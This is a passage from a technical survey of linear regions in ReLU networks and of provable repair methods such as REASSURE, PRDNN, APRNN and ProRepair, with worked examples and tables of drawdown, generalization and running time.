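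| 5 | 5,030,000 | 9.80 | 10 | 71 |

The theoretical limit on the diameter is 17⁴ = 83,521 for all of these networks. Even the estimates are probably too high. Gaines and Bi estimated the diameter as the midpoint between an upper and a lower bound. For one layer of 16 units, this gave 19 to 23, although a straight line can cross only 16 borders.

Five million regions lie within about 70 steps of each other, so the number of borders between two inputs is a coarse measure of how different they are. Researchers often count the units whose states differ instead. Gaines and Bi prefer the length of the route between the inputs, because the route may cross a bent border more than once. In the ten-layer folding network, an extreme case, the first and last pieces between 0 and 1 are 1,023 borders apart, yet their activation patterns differ in only one unit.

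Regions that contain data tend to have more neighbors than average. Gaines and Bi located 10,000 training points in the regions of three networks, for handwritten digits, color photographs and California house prices. Regions with data usually had more than 2d neighbors, and this pattern grew stronger in the digit network during training. They do not fully explain the pattern. Sampling could account for part of it, because larger regions are more likely to contain a data point and may also have more faces.

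For digits and photographs, Gaines and Bi listed regions using only the network's last few layers, because listing them in pixel space was impractical. Those layers took 5 numbers as input for digits and 10 for photographs, so these results also do not describe regions of images.

### How training changes the density of borders

The density of borders near data falls early in training and then rises. In Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST networks, the average distance to a border increased quickly at first and then shrank more slowly. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern in small networks that distinguished 0s from 4s in images of 6 × 6 pixels. Their bound on the number of regions within 0.4 of an input fell for several epochs, or passes through the training data, and then rose. The same happened around random images, though less clearly.

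Much longer training can make the density fall again. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, set out to explain experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of regions near the data dropped late in training and borders gathered between the classes. They add a little random noise to every bias, which shifts the borders slightly, and calculate the average border area per unit of volume around each input. The average of this over the data is the network's local complexity:

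local complexity ≈ the sum over all units of the average of ‖∇a(x)‖ × ρ(a(x))

Here ρ is the probability density of the noise. A unit contributes most where its weighted sum is steep and close to zero. It contributes nothing on inputs where inactive units in later layers block it from affecting the output. For a network with one input, local complexity is the expected number of kinks per unit of length near the data.

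Patel and Montúfar trained a network with four layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images, starting from weights twice the usual size. Late in training, local complexity and the average steepness of the output both fell, and the network became harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. They proved that, apart from small corrections, the average steepness is at most the local complexity times a factor that grows with how strongly later layers amplify changes. So if a network has few borders near the data, its output must be fairly flat there unless the amplification is large. In some other runs the amplification changed too, and the relationship was less simple.

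They also identified two conditions that keep local complexity low. One is small weights. The networks they trained with a stronger penalty on large weights typically had lower local complexity. The other condition is that each layer's output varies in only a few independent directions as the input changes. In a network trained on random Gaussian data, the number of these directions and the local complexity dropped together, but on other data their relationship was more complicated.

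So an engineer cannot infer the size of the linear regions around data from a network's architecture and accuracy. A patch confined to one region might affect more of the data after long training than after a few epochs.

### How much the affine function changes at a border

Suppose that two neighboring regions differ in the state of one unit, and that the network has one output. The gradient of the output then changes at the border by

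(the unit's effect on the output) × ∇a

where the effect is how much the output rises per unit of increase in that unit's activation. This is why the slope at x = 1 changes ten times as much in f as in h, the network from the previous section with the same borders: the unit's effect is 1 in f and 0.1 in h. Many small changes can also add up if they point in similar directions.

Zhang and Wu measured how similar the gradients of nearby regions are. They moved up to 0.2 units from each of 1,000 test digits in 100 random directions, chosen so that the class scores stayed constant within the starting region. In each new region, they took the gradient of the difference between the two highest class scores and compared its direction, but not its length, with that of the gradient at the digit. The gradients usually pointed in very similar directions, though slightly less so with batch normalization.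 They also mention earlier work on very deep networks, in which the similarity falls quickly with depth until the gradients resemble random noise.

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, compare the number of regions with how far the network departs from a straight line. They draw a path between two inputs, connect the outputs at its ends with a straight line, and measure the area between that line and the network's actual output. For f, the straight line from x = 0 to x = 2 rises from 0 to 3. At x = 1 the line is at 1.5 and f is at 1, so the gap is a triangle with area 0.5. For h, the area is 0.05. The path crosses the same border for both functions, but the area is ten times as large for f.

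They applied this to image classifiers of increasing width, after giving 20% of the training photographs wrong labels. The number of regions along paths between training images kept growing with width. The departure from a straight line also grew at first, but it fell, along with the error on test images, once the networks were large enough to fit all the training labels. Gamba and colleagues connect this fall with neighboring regions becoming more alike. In wide networks, a path between inputs can therefore cross many region borders while the function stays close to affine.

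This weakens the argument that a fix should stop at a border. Even editing the outgoing weight of the unit that switches there causes no sudden change, because the unit's activation is zero at the border and grows gradually beyond it.

### Whether borders track meaning

Borders could still help predict spread if they tended to separate inputs with different meanings. Black and colleagues made three predictions about this and tested them on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT2-small, a language model. They chose a layer and used the on-off states of units in that layer and later ones to divide the layer's activations into polytopes. GPT2-small has smooth activation functions, so its on-off states do not mark exact linear regions.

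Directions in activation space are weighted combinations of units, and some respond to several unrelated things, such as dog noses and metal poles. Black and colleagues first predicted that each of these meanings would occupy its own group of polytopes. In both models, they used a clustering algorithm to group activations that were close together. Most clusters had a single recognizable meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or a particular emotional state. In GPT2-small, grouping activations by their on-off patterns alone also gave meaningful clusters, including one for "http" and "https".

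They count this as support, but it is weak evidence that borders matter. As they point out, a network is approximately smooth, so close activations should have similar meanings anyway. On-off patterns also contain a lot of information about where an activation is. Black and colleagues used a standard method to extract 64 directions from a layer of GPT2-small, and these mostly had one meaning each. On a strong version of their view, the meaning should change as a direction crosses borders.

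Black and colleagues also predicted that borders would be denser between activations with different meanings. For pairs of photographs, they counted the units whose states differed and divided by the distance between the activations. In trained InceptionV1, the density was higher for photographs of different classes than for those of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew in later layers, and was absent in an untrained network. This is better evidence because it accounts for distance. The count misses units that switch twice between two activations, which probably lowers the measured density for distant pairs. Photographs of different classes tend to be farther apart, so this bias would make the difference look smaller. They ran this test only on images.

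The remaining prediction was that borders show how far a direction keeps its meaning. If we scale up an activation far enough, the classifier's output changes class, and Black and colleagues expected this to happen where borders are dense. They found a dense band of borders about halfway between the original activation and zero, but many class changes happened at large activations, where borders were sparse. The same band appeared when they started from random noise. They concluded that borders mark at most the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

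Black and colleagues attach meaning to a cluster of nearby polytopes with similar affine functions, not to a single polytope. If a misclassified photograph belongs to a cluster of thousands of polytopes with the same meaning, a fix confined to one of them would leave most similar photographs misclassified. To repair the whole cluster, a fix would have to cross many borders and stop only where they become dense. But the density of borders differs so little between pairs of the same class and pairs of different classes that it would give an engineer only a weak indication of where to stop.

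## Fixes confined to one linear region

If linear regions predict how far any fix spreads, they should do so for REASSURE, the repair method that Fu and Li based on them. REASSURE leaves the network's original parameters unchanged and adds patches confined to linear regions, like the one that corrected f(1.5) earlier.

### Building the patch

Fu and Li illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden units:

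y = relu(a) + relu(b), where a = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 and b = 2x₁ − x₂

The specification requires y to stay between 0 and 2, but the network gives 2.6 at (0.9, 0.9).

REASSURE begins by finding the inequalities that define the faulty input's region. At (0.9, 0.9), a = 1.7 and b = 0.9, so both units are active. The region is the set of allowed inputs with a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. It has four sides, and within it y = a + b = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. In a deeper network, the method computes each hidden unit's inequality from the value and gradient of the unit's weighted sum at the faulty input.

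The next step is to choose a correction p by linear programming, which minimizes a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The correction must be affine, and it must bring every output in the region within the specification. Among the corrections that do this, the program picks one whose largest value in the region, ignoring sign, is as small as possible. An affine function reaches its extremes at corners, so in this example we only need to check four points:

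| Corner | Original output | Allowed correction | Chosen correction | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | −2 to 0 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | −3 to −1 | −1 | 2 |

The output at (1, 1) has to fall by at least 1, so the largest change in any valid correction is at least 1. The correction in the table, p = −(3x₁ + x₂ − 1)/3, reduces every output in the region by a third, and its largest change is exactly 1. The patch printed in the paper, −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, is invalid because it lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3.

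A region of 784-pixel images has far too many corners to list, so Fu and Li use a standard result called duality. An affine function is never negative on a region if we can write it as a sum of the region's inequalities, each multiplied by a nonnegative number, plus a nonnegative constant. In the example, the corrected output is (2/3)a + (2/3)b, which cannot be negative where a and b are not. Also, 2 minus the corrected output is 2(1 − x₁) + (2/3)(1 − x₂), so the output cannot exceed 2. The solver solves for the correction and the multipliers together, and the size of its problem depends on the number of inequalities instead of the number of corners.

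The correction p is still an affine function of every input, so adding it directly would change the output everywhere. REASSURE therefore builds a support network g that equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 outside. For a single inequality a ≥ 0, it uses

s(a) = relu(γa + 1) − relu(γa)

This is 1 when a is zero or more, 0 when a is below −1/γ, and a straight slope in between. The number γ sets how steep the slope is. For the two inequalities of the example, the support network is

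g = relu(s(a) + s(b) − 1)

which is 1 only if both inequalities hold. With m inequalities, the constant to subtract is m − 1.

Multiplying p by g would confine the correction, but a product of two varying functions is not piecewise linear. Fu and Li combine them with two more ReLUs:

h = relu(p + Kg − K) − relu(−p + Kg − K)

Here K is at least |p| on every allowed input, and in the example K = 1. Inside the region g = 1, so h = relu(p) − relu(−p) = p. Where g = 0, neither ReLU is active and h = 0. Where g is between 0 and 1, h is p moved toward zero by K(1 − g), stopping at zero. The repaired network outputs y + h and is still continuous and piecewise linear.

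### What the theorems guarantee

Fu and Li prove that the repaired network meets the specification throughout the patched region, and that a patch exists for any faulty region. Such a patch exists because the network is affine on the region, so an affine correction can cancel its output and replace it with any constant that the specification allows. They also prove that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the number of faulty regions.

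The exact bound on side effects described earlier holds once γ is large enough. A steep enough fade ends before it reaches any region that does not touch the patched one, so outputs there stay the same. Touching regions that met the specification still meet it. On the shared border, the old output and the fully corrected output are both allowed, and the faded output lies between them. Because the specification consists of linear inequalities, anything between two allowed outputs is also allowed. Beyond the border, a steep fade removes the correction before p has changed much.

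Regions that share only a corner count as touching. In the example, all four of the network's regions meet at (0.2, 0.4), so the guarantee of unchanged outputs doesn't cover the three regions outside the fixed one. Only the weaker guarantee applies to them.

By the minimality theorem, if γ is large enough, no other network that is affine on the region and satisfies the specification there has a smaller maximum change than the patch. This holds because any such network differs from the original by an affine function on the region, and that function is among the candidates in the linear program.

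This is a narrow sense of "minimal", since it ignores how many inputs change. In the example, outputs exceed 2 on only 30% of the faulty region, but the patch changes the output everywhere in the region except at one corner. Capping the output at 2 would have the same largest change and leave the other 70% alone, but the cap isn't an affine correction because it bends inside the region. The smallest affine correction also isn't unique. The function 1 − 2x₁ is valid too and has a largest change of 1, but it raises the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to 0.6, where the other correction leaves it at 0. So even for a fix designed around one region, the region determines where outputs change but not their new values.

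*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) points out that the guarantees can fail when a repair involves several inputs. Suppose three faulty inputs, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, share a region, and their outputs must be at most 0.4, at least 0.5 and at most 0.5, respectively. An affine function that meets the first two conditions rises by at least 0.1 from 2.5 to 3, so it reaches at least 0.6 at 3.5 and violates the third. No single affine correction can meet all three, although a network with another kink could. According to the paper, the REASSURE software does not detect such conflicts and returns an incorrect network.

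Neighboring regions cause a related problem because both support networks equal 1 on the shared border, so adding the two patches would apply both corrections there. Fu and Li instead extend one correction across both regions, then add the difference between the two corrections on the second region. Near the border, the output moves gradually from one correction to the other. If the regions have the same specification, every output in this transition is allowed. Tao and colleagues note that when the specifications differ, outputs on the border may violate both.

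### The cost of a steep edge

A larger γ reduces the spread outside the region but makes the output change more abruptly. Along the bottom edge of the example's input square, where x₂ = 0, the original network's output is 2x₁, so it rises with slope 2 and reaches 2 at the region's corner, (1, 0). The patch must lower the output there to 1.33.

| γ | Where the output starts to change | Slope from there to the corner |
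|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 2 |
| 10 | x₁ = 0.939 | −9 |
| 100 | x₁ = 0.993 | −99 |

With γ = 100, two inputs less than 0.01 apart can have outputs of 1.99 and 1.33. The outputs in this example stay between 0 and 2 for every γ, so a gentle fade would be safe. It might not be safe in a large network, because the regions are so thin. Hanin and Rolnick measured average distances to a border as low as 0.002. If a correction of size 1 has to disappear within that distance, its slope is 500. The output for an image in that narrow band would be very sensitive to small changes in the image, though few images are likely to fall there.

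The fade is necessary only because the repaired network has to be continuous. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) repair controllers that don't have to be continuous. These controllers divide the possible states of a system, such as a car's position and speed, into boxes called policy cells, and take one fixed action in each cell. A patch can replace the action in one cell without changing the others.

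Even though this repair changes the controller's function in only a few cells, it can have distant effects, because a different action leads to different states later, and the system may pass through cells it never reached before. After each repair, the method of Kresse and colleagues therefore resumes its safety check from the earliest time step that the repair could affect.

### Results on digits and aircraft advisories

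Fu and Li went beyond the ten misread digits mentioned earlier and repaired as many as 100. They took these images from the same 10,000 MNIST test images they used to measure accuracy. Accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.1% after 10 repairs, 98.2% after 20, 98.5% after 50 and 99.0% after 100.

These are the gains we would expect if only the repaired images changed, since ten images are 0.1% of the test set and a hundred are 1%. Given the rounding, the patches could have had a net effect on at most about ten other images. The experiment therefore supports the claim that side effects are small, but the rise in accuracy is not evidence that the repairs generalized.

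The aircraft experiment suits region patches better. HCAS is a simplified collision-avoidance system whose networks advise an aircraft when to turn. The network Fu and Li repaired has only three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units. They could list every linear region within the inputs covered by one safety rule, and found 87 that broke it. REASSURE repaired all 87 within a few seconds. None of the correct regions they checked became incorrect, and accuracy stayed close to the original 97.9%. PRDNN, the weight-editing method of Sotoudeh and Thakur, also repaired all 87, but accuracy fell below 90%.

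When a network has three input variables, a manageable number of regions can cover everything the safety rule applies to. Patching those regions repairs every faulty input, including those nobody has tested. With 784 input variables, this isn't possible, so an engineer can only patch the regions that contain known errors.

### The lookup-table objection

A lookup table is about the simplest local fix. It stores each faulty input with its correct answer and overrides the network only when that exact input appears, so it has no side effects but corrects nothing else. Tao and colleagues compared REASSURE with a lookup table, with PRDNN and with their own weight-editing method, APRNN. They repaired each of three networks on 100 foggy digits, then measured generalization on 9,000 other foggy digits and drawdown on the 10,000 clean test images. Each cell below gives drawdown, then generalization,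 in percentage points.

| Network | REASSURE | Lookup table | PRDNN | APRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 100 units | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2.1 / 23.3 | 1.3 / 31.5 |
| 9 layers of 100 units | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9.6 / 9.2 | 2.7 / 19.1 |
| 9 layers of 200 units | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3.9 / 6.6 | 1.4 / 24.7 |

(The layer counts include the output layer, which has ten units.)

REASSURE and the lookup table have identical scores. The original networks misclassified more than 80% of the other foggy digits, so they had plenty of room for improvement.

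Another of their experiments was more favorable to REASSURE. Tao and colleagues took five misclassified foggy 8s and rotated each to seven angles between −30° and 30°. With REASSURE, they patched 500 faulty regions among all the blends of each digit's seven versions. The test images included the same five digits, rotated in steps of 1° over the same range. The network had classified 36% of these correctly, and the 500 patches did not raise that figure. APRNN, repairing the same 500 points, raised accuracy by 52 percentage points.

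Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, covered more kinds of damage. They repaired 100 digits for each of the 15 image sets in a standard collection of digits corrupted by fog, blur, added stripes and other effects. These are their averages for a network with six layers of 100 units. Their own method, ProRepair, edits weights in the early layers.

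| Method | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on other corrupted digits | Seconds per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 96.29% | 75.26% | – |
| REASSURE | 96.29% | 75.39% | 1,921 |
| PRDNN | 93.76% | 76.71% | 5 |
| APRNN | 93.44% | 80.25% | 100 |
| ProRepair | 95.60% | 88.08% | 1.6 |

Even REASSURE's gain of 0.13 points is doubtful. Ten of the 15 sets showed no gain. The largest gain, 0.67 points, was on the "identity" set, which contains uncorrupted digits. A gain there should also have raised accuracy on the clean test images, but the reported figure did not change. Ma and colleagues conclude that REASSURE "essentially acts as a look-up table".

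The comparison is fair for images but not for the method in general. A region patch corrects infinitely many inputs, so a table of single inputs could not have repaired the 87 regions in the aircraft network. On images, the patches fail to generalize because the regions are so thin. Even in the smallest network of the first comparison, another foggy 7 would benefit from the repaired one's patch only if all 200 hidden units were in the same state for both images.

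The zero drawdown has the same cause. A patch that reaches no other foggy digit is unlikely to reach a clean one either. So these experiments confirm that the side effects are small, but they can't show that REASSURE distinguishes inputs that should change from those that shouldn't.

### Size and running time

Each patch has to store its region's inequalities, so it can be larger than the network it repairs. Tao and colleagues count the new parameters per region as

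(inputs + 1) × (outputs + hidden units) + 1

Each patch has parameters for one affine function per output's correction, one per hidden unit's inequality, and the constant K. The smallest digit network has 784 inputs, 10 outputs and 200 hidden units, so each patch adds 785 × 210 + 1 = 164,851 parameters to the network's original 89,610. The 500 patches for rotated digits increased another network from 150,210 parameters to 318,075,710, 2,117 times as many. Classifying one image then took a minute and 8 GB of graphics memory.

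Many of the inequalities may be redundant, and removing them makes the patch smaller. In the aircraft network, Fu and Li reduced the 125 inequalities of a region to 3.28 on average. Each patch needed only 66 new parameters, compared with about 3,000 in the original network. This reduction depends on the small number of inputs. In the smallest digit network, whose first layer has 100 units, Gaines and Bi's lower limit on the number of neighbors means that at least half of the 200 inequalities are necessary.

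Computing the patches is also slow. For 100 foggy digits, REASSURE took about 8 minutes on the smallest of the three networks that Tao and colleagues tested and 4 hours and 16 minutes on the largest. The lookup table took less than a second. Ma and colleagues say REASSURE takes this long because it must work out the activation pattern and the region separately for each faulty input. These times don't contradict the theorem that REASSURE runs in polynomial time, since a polynomial can still grow quickly.

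### Patching a hidden layer

Fu and Li offer a way to make patches smaller and more general. They split the network in two at a hidden layer. The early part turns an input into a list of activations, called features, and the late part turns the features into an output. They then treat the late part as a separate network and patch the linear region that contains the faulty input's features.

The patched set is larger because only the units in the late part now have to be in the same state for two images, instead of every hidden unit. The patch therefore covers the faulty input's original region and may cover many others, including some far away.

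The folding layer t from earlier, for example, gives the same value, 0.6, for x = 0.3 and x = 0.7. Suppose the next layer also computes t, so that its kink at 0.5 divides the feature space between 0 and 1 into two regions. A patch on the features from 0.5 to 1 changes the output for every x between 0.25 and 0.75, which is two regions of the input space. An engineer who repairs the output at x = 0.3 also changes the output at x = 0.7 by the same amount.

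If the early part maps two inputs to similar features because they mean similar things, this spread is generalization. Two foggy 7s, for example, might have features in the same region even though their pixels are in different ones. But if the early part has confused two things it should distinguish, the patch applies the same correction to both. Fu and Li acknowledge that the repair remains sound and local in the feature space but no longer guarantees that distant inputs keep their outputs.

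The choice of layer controls how far a patch can spread. Patching from the input gives the thin regions that made REASSURE resemble a lookup table. If only the affine output layer remains after the split, there are no ReLUs left to divide the feature space, so the whole space is one region and the patch amounts to a change in the output layer's weights that affects every input. The theory doesn't determine which layer between these extremes has regions that match what an engineer means by "similar".

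Fu and Li repaired AlexNet, an image classifier, with feature-space patches that each added about 500,000 parameters, 0.1% of what a patch on the pixels would have needed. They suggest that feature-space patches might also generalize better, but leave a detailed study to future work.

A later method, from *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), also adds patches but does not use linear regions to decide where they apply. It gives each repaired image a neighborhood containing every image that differs from it by at most a chosen amount r in each pixel, and a separate test switches the patch on for inputs in that neighborhood. The patch is a small network that works on features. Training continues until a verifier proves that every image in the neighborhood gets the right class, or until a time limit runs out.

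Here the engineer chooses r, so the size of the repaired set no longer depends on where the network's borders are. To help other images, Chi and colleagues also assign patches to inputs outside all the neighborhoods, using a heuristic to guess which patch will make each input most robust. An input far from every repair can now receive a different output, so the method loses the advantage that made region patches attractive.

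## Fixes that change a network's weights

Most fixes edit the network's weights and have no support network like the one that confines a REASSURE patch to its region. We can still calculate where such a fix changes the output, and the calculation involves linear regions.

As the moved kink showed, a weight or bias that feeds a ReLU helps set both the affine function in every region where that unit is active and the place where the unit switches. Weights in the output layer feed no ReLU, so they help set only the affine functions.

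### The effect of changing one layer

Let h(x) be the list of values that a layer receives when the network's input is x. The layer multiplies h(x) by its weight matrix W to get its weighted sums. If a fix adds a matrix D to W, these sums change by D h(x). (A bias counts as a weight on an extra value that is always 1.)

Now suppose that no unit in this layer or a later one switches at x. Each active unit passes its change on, each inactive unit blocks it, and the next layer's weights combine what remains. Repeating this up to the output multiplies D h(x) by a single matrix B(x), the linear part of the affine map from this layer's sums to the output. The output therefore moves by

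B(x) D h(x)

In the three-unit network f, the output layer receives relu(x), relu(x − 1) and relu(x − 2). Zeroing the second output weight makes D = (0, −1, 0), and B(x) is 1 because no layers follow. The formula gives −relu(x − 1), which is correct for every input. For the lowered bias, D h(x) is −0.5 at the second unit, and B(x) is 1 where that unit is active and 0 elsewhere. The formula gives a drop of 0.5 for every x above 1, which is correct except between 1 and 1.5, where the fix switches the unit off.

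The region of x affects the formula only through B(x) and h(x). If the unit that switches at a border is in a layer before the edited one, B(x) is the same on both sides and h(x) is continuous, so the fix has the same effect just before and just after the border. If the unit is in the edited layer or a later one, B(x) changes, but only by the contribution of paths through that unit. Crossing a border stops the effect only if the whole product becomes zero on the other side. This happens when the changed weights take input only from inactive units, when they feed only inactive units, or when the contributions cancel.

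Many edits have the simple form D = u vᵀ, in which the entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. The output then moves by

(v · h(x)) B(x) u

v · h(x) measures how strongly the layer's input at x matches the direction v, and it sets how much of the fix applies at x. B(x)u is the resulting change in the output per unit of v · h(x). For the zeroed weight, v selects the second unit, so v · h(x) is 0 at x = 0.5, 0.5 at the repaired input 1.5, and 2 at x = 3. The fix is therefore four times as strong at 3 as at the repaired input. A single step of gradient descent on one input x₀ also changes each layer this way, with v proportional to h(x₀).

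### Separating borders from values

PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, makes the formula exact by using two copies of the network. One copy, the activation channel, keeps the original weights and only determines which units are active. The other, the value channel, computes the output. Each of its units outputs its own weighted sum if the matching unit in the activation channel is active, and zero otherwise. Before a repair, the copies are identical, so together they compute the original function. The repair changes one layer of the value channel.

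Because the activation channel never changes, no unit switches, however large D is. The formula therefore holds at every input, and the borders stay where they were, but the affine functions can change in many regions at once. If we lower the second bias of f in the value channel only, the unit stays active above 1 and contributes x − 1.5. The output falls by exactly 0.5 in both regions above 1, including at x = 10.

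This also makes the output jump from about 1 to about 0.5 as the input rises past 1. An ordinary ReLU network can't jump like this because it is continuous. When a repair has to hold at a border, Sotoudeh and Thakur impose its conditions once for each region that meets there. Separating the channels makes no difference when the repair changes the output layer, since no ReLU comes after it.

With the switching removed, repair becomes a linear program. For each repaired input, the new output is the old one plus a known matrix times the unknown changes in the layer's weights. Requiring the correct class to score at least as high as every other class gives a set of linear inequalities. The solver either finds the smallest change that satisfies them all or proves that no change to that layer can satisfy them.

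The method doesn't need linear regions to repair single inputs. With a smooth activation function, each value unit uses the tangent line at the point computed by the activation channel, so the output is still linear in the changed weights. Regions matter when the repair has to cover a whole line or polygon of inputs. They divide it into pieces on which the network is affine, so repairing the corners of the pieces is enough. The 100 lines between clear and foggy digits had 16,024 such corners. The regions here determine how many conditions the repair must meet, which is separate from how far it spreads.

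### Small weight changes and large effects

A small change in the weights can change the function a lot. Suppose f(1.5) must become 1.5 and only the three outgoing weights can change. At 1.5 the hidden units give 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so changes d₁, d₂ and d₃ move the output by 1.5d₁ + 0.5d₂, which must equal −0.5. PRDNN can measure the size of a change by the sum of the absolute values of d₁, d₂ and d₃ or by the largest of those values. The sum is smallest when d₁ = −1/3 and the others are zero. The largest value is minimized by d₁ = d₂ = −0.25.

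| Input | Original output | Second weight set to 0 | Smallest total change | Smallest maximum change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 3 | −6 | −0.33 | −1.75 |

Zeroing the second weight is the largest of the three changes by either measure, and it changes f(10) the most, yet it is the only one that leaves f(0.5) unchanged. The last column also depends on the solver's arbitrary choice of d₃. Because the third unit is inactive at 1.5, d₃ can be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.25 without increasing the maximum, and this choice alone can move f(10) by 2 in either direction. Tao and colleagues describe minimizing the change as a proxy for low drawdown, which is fair.

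A fix can also spread widely without high drawdown. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a collision-avoidance network with five inputs so that it obeyed a safety rule on ten planes through the input space. They changed only the last layer because the solver proved that no other single layer would work. The repaired network obeyed the rule on 5,176 of 5,466 inputs from other planes where the original had broken it. It also stayed correct on all 5,466 tested inputs that had been correct before, while fine-tuning broke 650 of them.

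### Drawdown by layer

In the same paper's experiment with commonly misclassified photographs, the choice of layer mattered more than the choice between PRDNN and fine-tuning. The network was SqueezeNet, an 18-layer image classifier, cut down to nine classes. The experiment tested separate repairs to ten of its layers, using 100 to 752 photographs. The table gives drawdown in percentage points.

| Photographs repaired | PRDNN, best layer | PRDNN, worst layer | Fine-tuning, two settings |
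|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 10.2 and 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 13.8 and 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 15.4 and 13.4 |

Every PRDNN repair here is the smallest possible for its layer, including the one with a drawdown of 58.8 points. The comparison with fine-tuning somewhat favors PRDNN, because its best layer was selected for having the lowest drawdown on the same 500 or so images used to report that drawdown. An engineer would have to choose the layer using other images. With 752 photographs, the solver proved that two of the ten layers had no repair and ran out of time on a third.

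Repairing an early layer generally caused much higher drawdown than repairing a late one. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that a change to an early layer passes through many later layers, so B(x) can differ greatly between a repaired photograph and an ordinary one. The solver chooses D to suit B(x) only at the repaired photographs. Decoupling may make this worse. A value unit passes on its sum whenever its twin in the activation channel is active, even if the repair has made that sum negative. Later layers then receive negative values, which a ReLU never outputs.

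But the pattern did not hold for foggy digits. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried repairing each of the last two layers of a three-layer network. Repairing the earlier layer caused less drawdown than repairing the last one, 2.4 points against 5.9, with slightly less generalization, 42.9 points against 46.0. The earlier layer has about ten times as many weights, so the solver could probably spread the repair over smaller changes. Fine-tuning at one learning rate beat the last-layer repair on both measures, with 3.2 points of drawdown and 60.0 of generalization, but at a higher learning rate its drawdown was 31.4 points.

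### Holding activation patterns fixed in an ordinary network

A decoupled network has a different architecture from the original, and Tao and colleagues wanted a repair that changes only the values of existing parameters. Without a separate activation channel, a unit can switch between active and inactive as its weights change, and the output is then no longer linear in D. APRNN prevents this at the repaired inputs by adding a linear inequality to the program for every unit from the edited layer onward. The inequality requires the unit's new weighted sum to be at least zero if the unit should be active on a repaired input, and negative if it should be inactive.

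Suppose that f(1.5) must fall from 2 to 1.4 and the hidden biases can change. Lowering the second bias alone can only bring the output down to 1.5, because the unit switches off after a drop of 0.5. By the formula, a drop of 0.6 would be enough, but the inequality excludes this false solution, so the solver has to lower the first unit's bias as well.

The solver can change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and every later one. It can't change the weights of two layers at once, because the output would then contain products of unknowns. An engineer can still repair several layers by running the solver repeatedly.

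The inequalities apply only at the repaired inputs. Elsewhere, units can switch and borders can move, so APRNN doesn't keep the regions fixed as PRDNN does, but it can change which region a repaired input belongs to. In the earlier example of three inputs in one region whose required outputs can't lie on a straight line, PRDNN and REASSURE both fail. APRNN succeeds if the engineer assigns one of the inputs a different activation pattern.

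To repair a whole polytope of inputs, APRNN changes the network until all the corners have the same activation pattern. Linear regions are convex, so the whole polytope then lies in one region, and correct outputs at the corners guarantee correct outputs throughout. Tao and colleagues did this for the five rotated foggy 8s from their comparison with REASSURE, requiring the network to classify every blend of each digit's versions as an 8. The repair took 59 seconds. Accuracy rose by 64 points on the same digits at other angles, by 61 points on other foggy 8s, and slightly on clean digits. However, every test image in the first two sets was an 8, so a network that had simply become more likely to classify any foggy digit as an 8 would have scored just as well.

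Here the engineer first chooses which inputs belong together, and the repair then reshapes the linear regions to fit, which reverses the order assumed in the argument from regions. Because each region is convex, giving two separate sets of inputs the same activation pattern also puts all the inputs between them in the same region. mPOLICE, a 2025 method for making a network affine on several sets, avoids this by giving each set its own pattern.

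APRNN also works on much larger image classifiers. Tao and colleagues used it on ResNet152 (60 million parameters) and VGG19 (144 million), correcting each network's classification of 50 foggy photographs by editing a layer near the end. Drawdown was 1.32 points for ResNet152 and 0.02 for VGG19. Generalization was 19 and 23 points, although the test images were the same 50 photographs with more or less fog. PRDNN ran out of memory on both networks.

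### Changing the early layers instead

Ma and colleagues object to repair methods that hold activation patterns constant. Requiring every repaired input to keep a given pattern adds many constraints, so there may be no solution, or the only solution may need large weight changes. They also argue that these methods have to edit the last few layers, because a change to an early layer would switch later units on or off unpredictably. The second point applies to APRNN but not to PRDNN, whose activation channel prevents switching.

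The ProRepair paper's evidence for its method is strongest for sets of inputs. In one test, 16 pixels of a digit could vary, giving a box with 65,536 corners. APRNN had to put all the corners in one linear region, and in the worst case the network lost 20 points of accuracy. ProRepair kept accuracy steady on the same task without forcing the box into a single region.

ProRepair splits the network at a hidden layer, as REASSURE does for feature-space patches. It freezes the late part and changes the early part so that each faulty input gets features that the late part already classifies correctly. It has two stages:

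1. Find target features. The method draws a small box around the faulty input's current features and calculates linear bounds on what the late part can output for anything inside the box. If the bounds don't prove that the whole box gets the correct class, it moves the center of the box to the point that looks best and tries again.
2. Move the features. Gradient descent changes the early part until the late part gives the correct class for every faulty input. If the features come within r of the center, where r is half the width of the box, they must be inside it, so the output must be correct.

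The early part makes up most of the network, because the frozen part contains only the last activation layer in small networks and the last two in larger ones.

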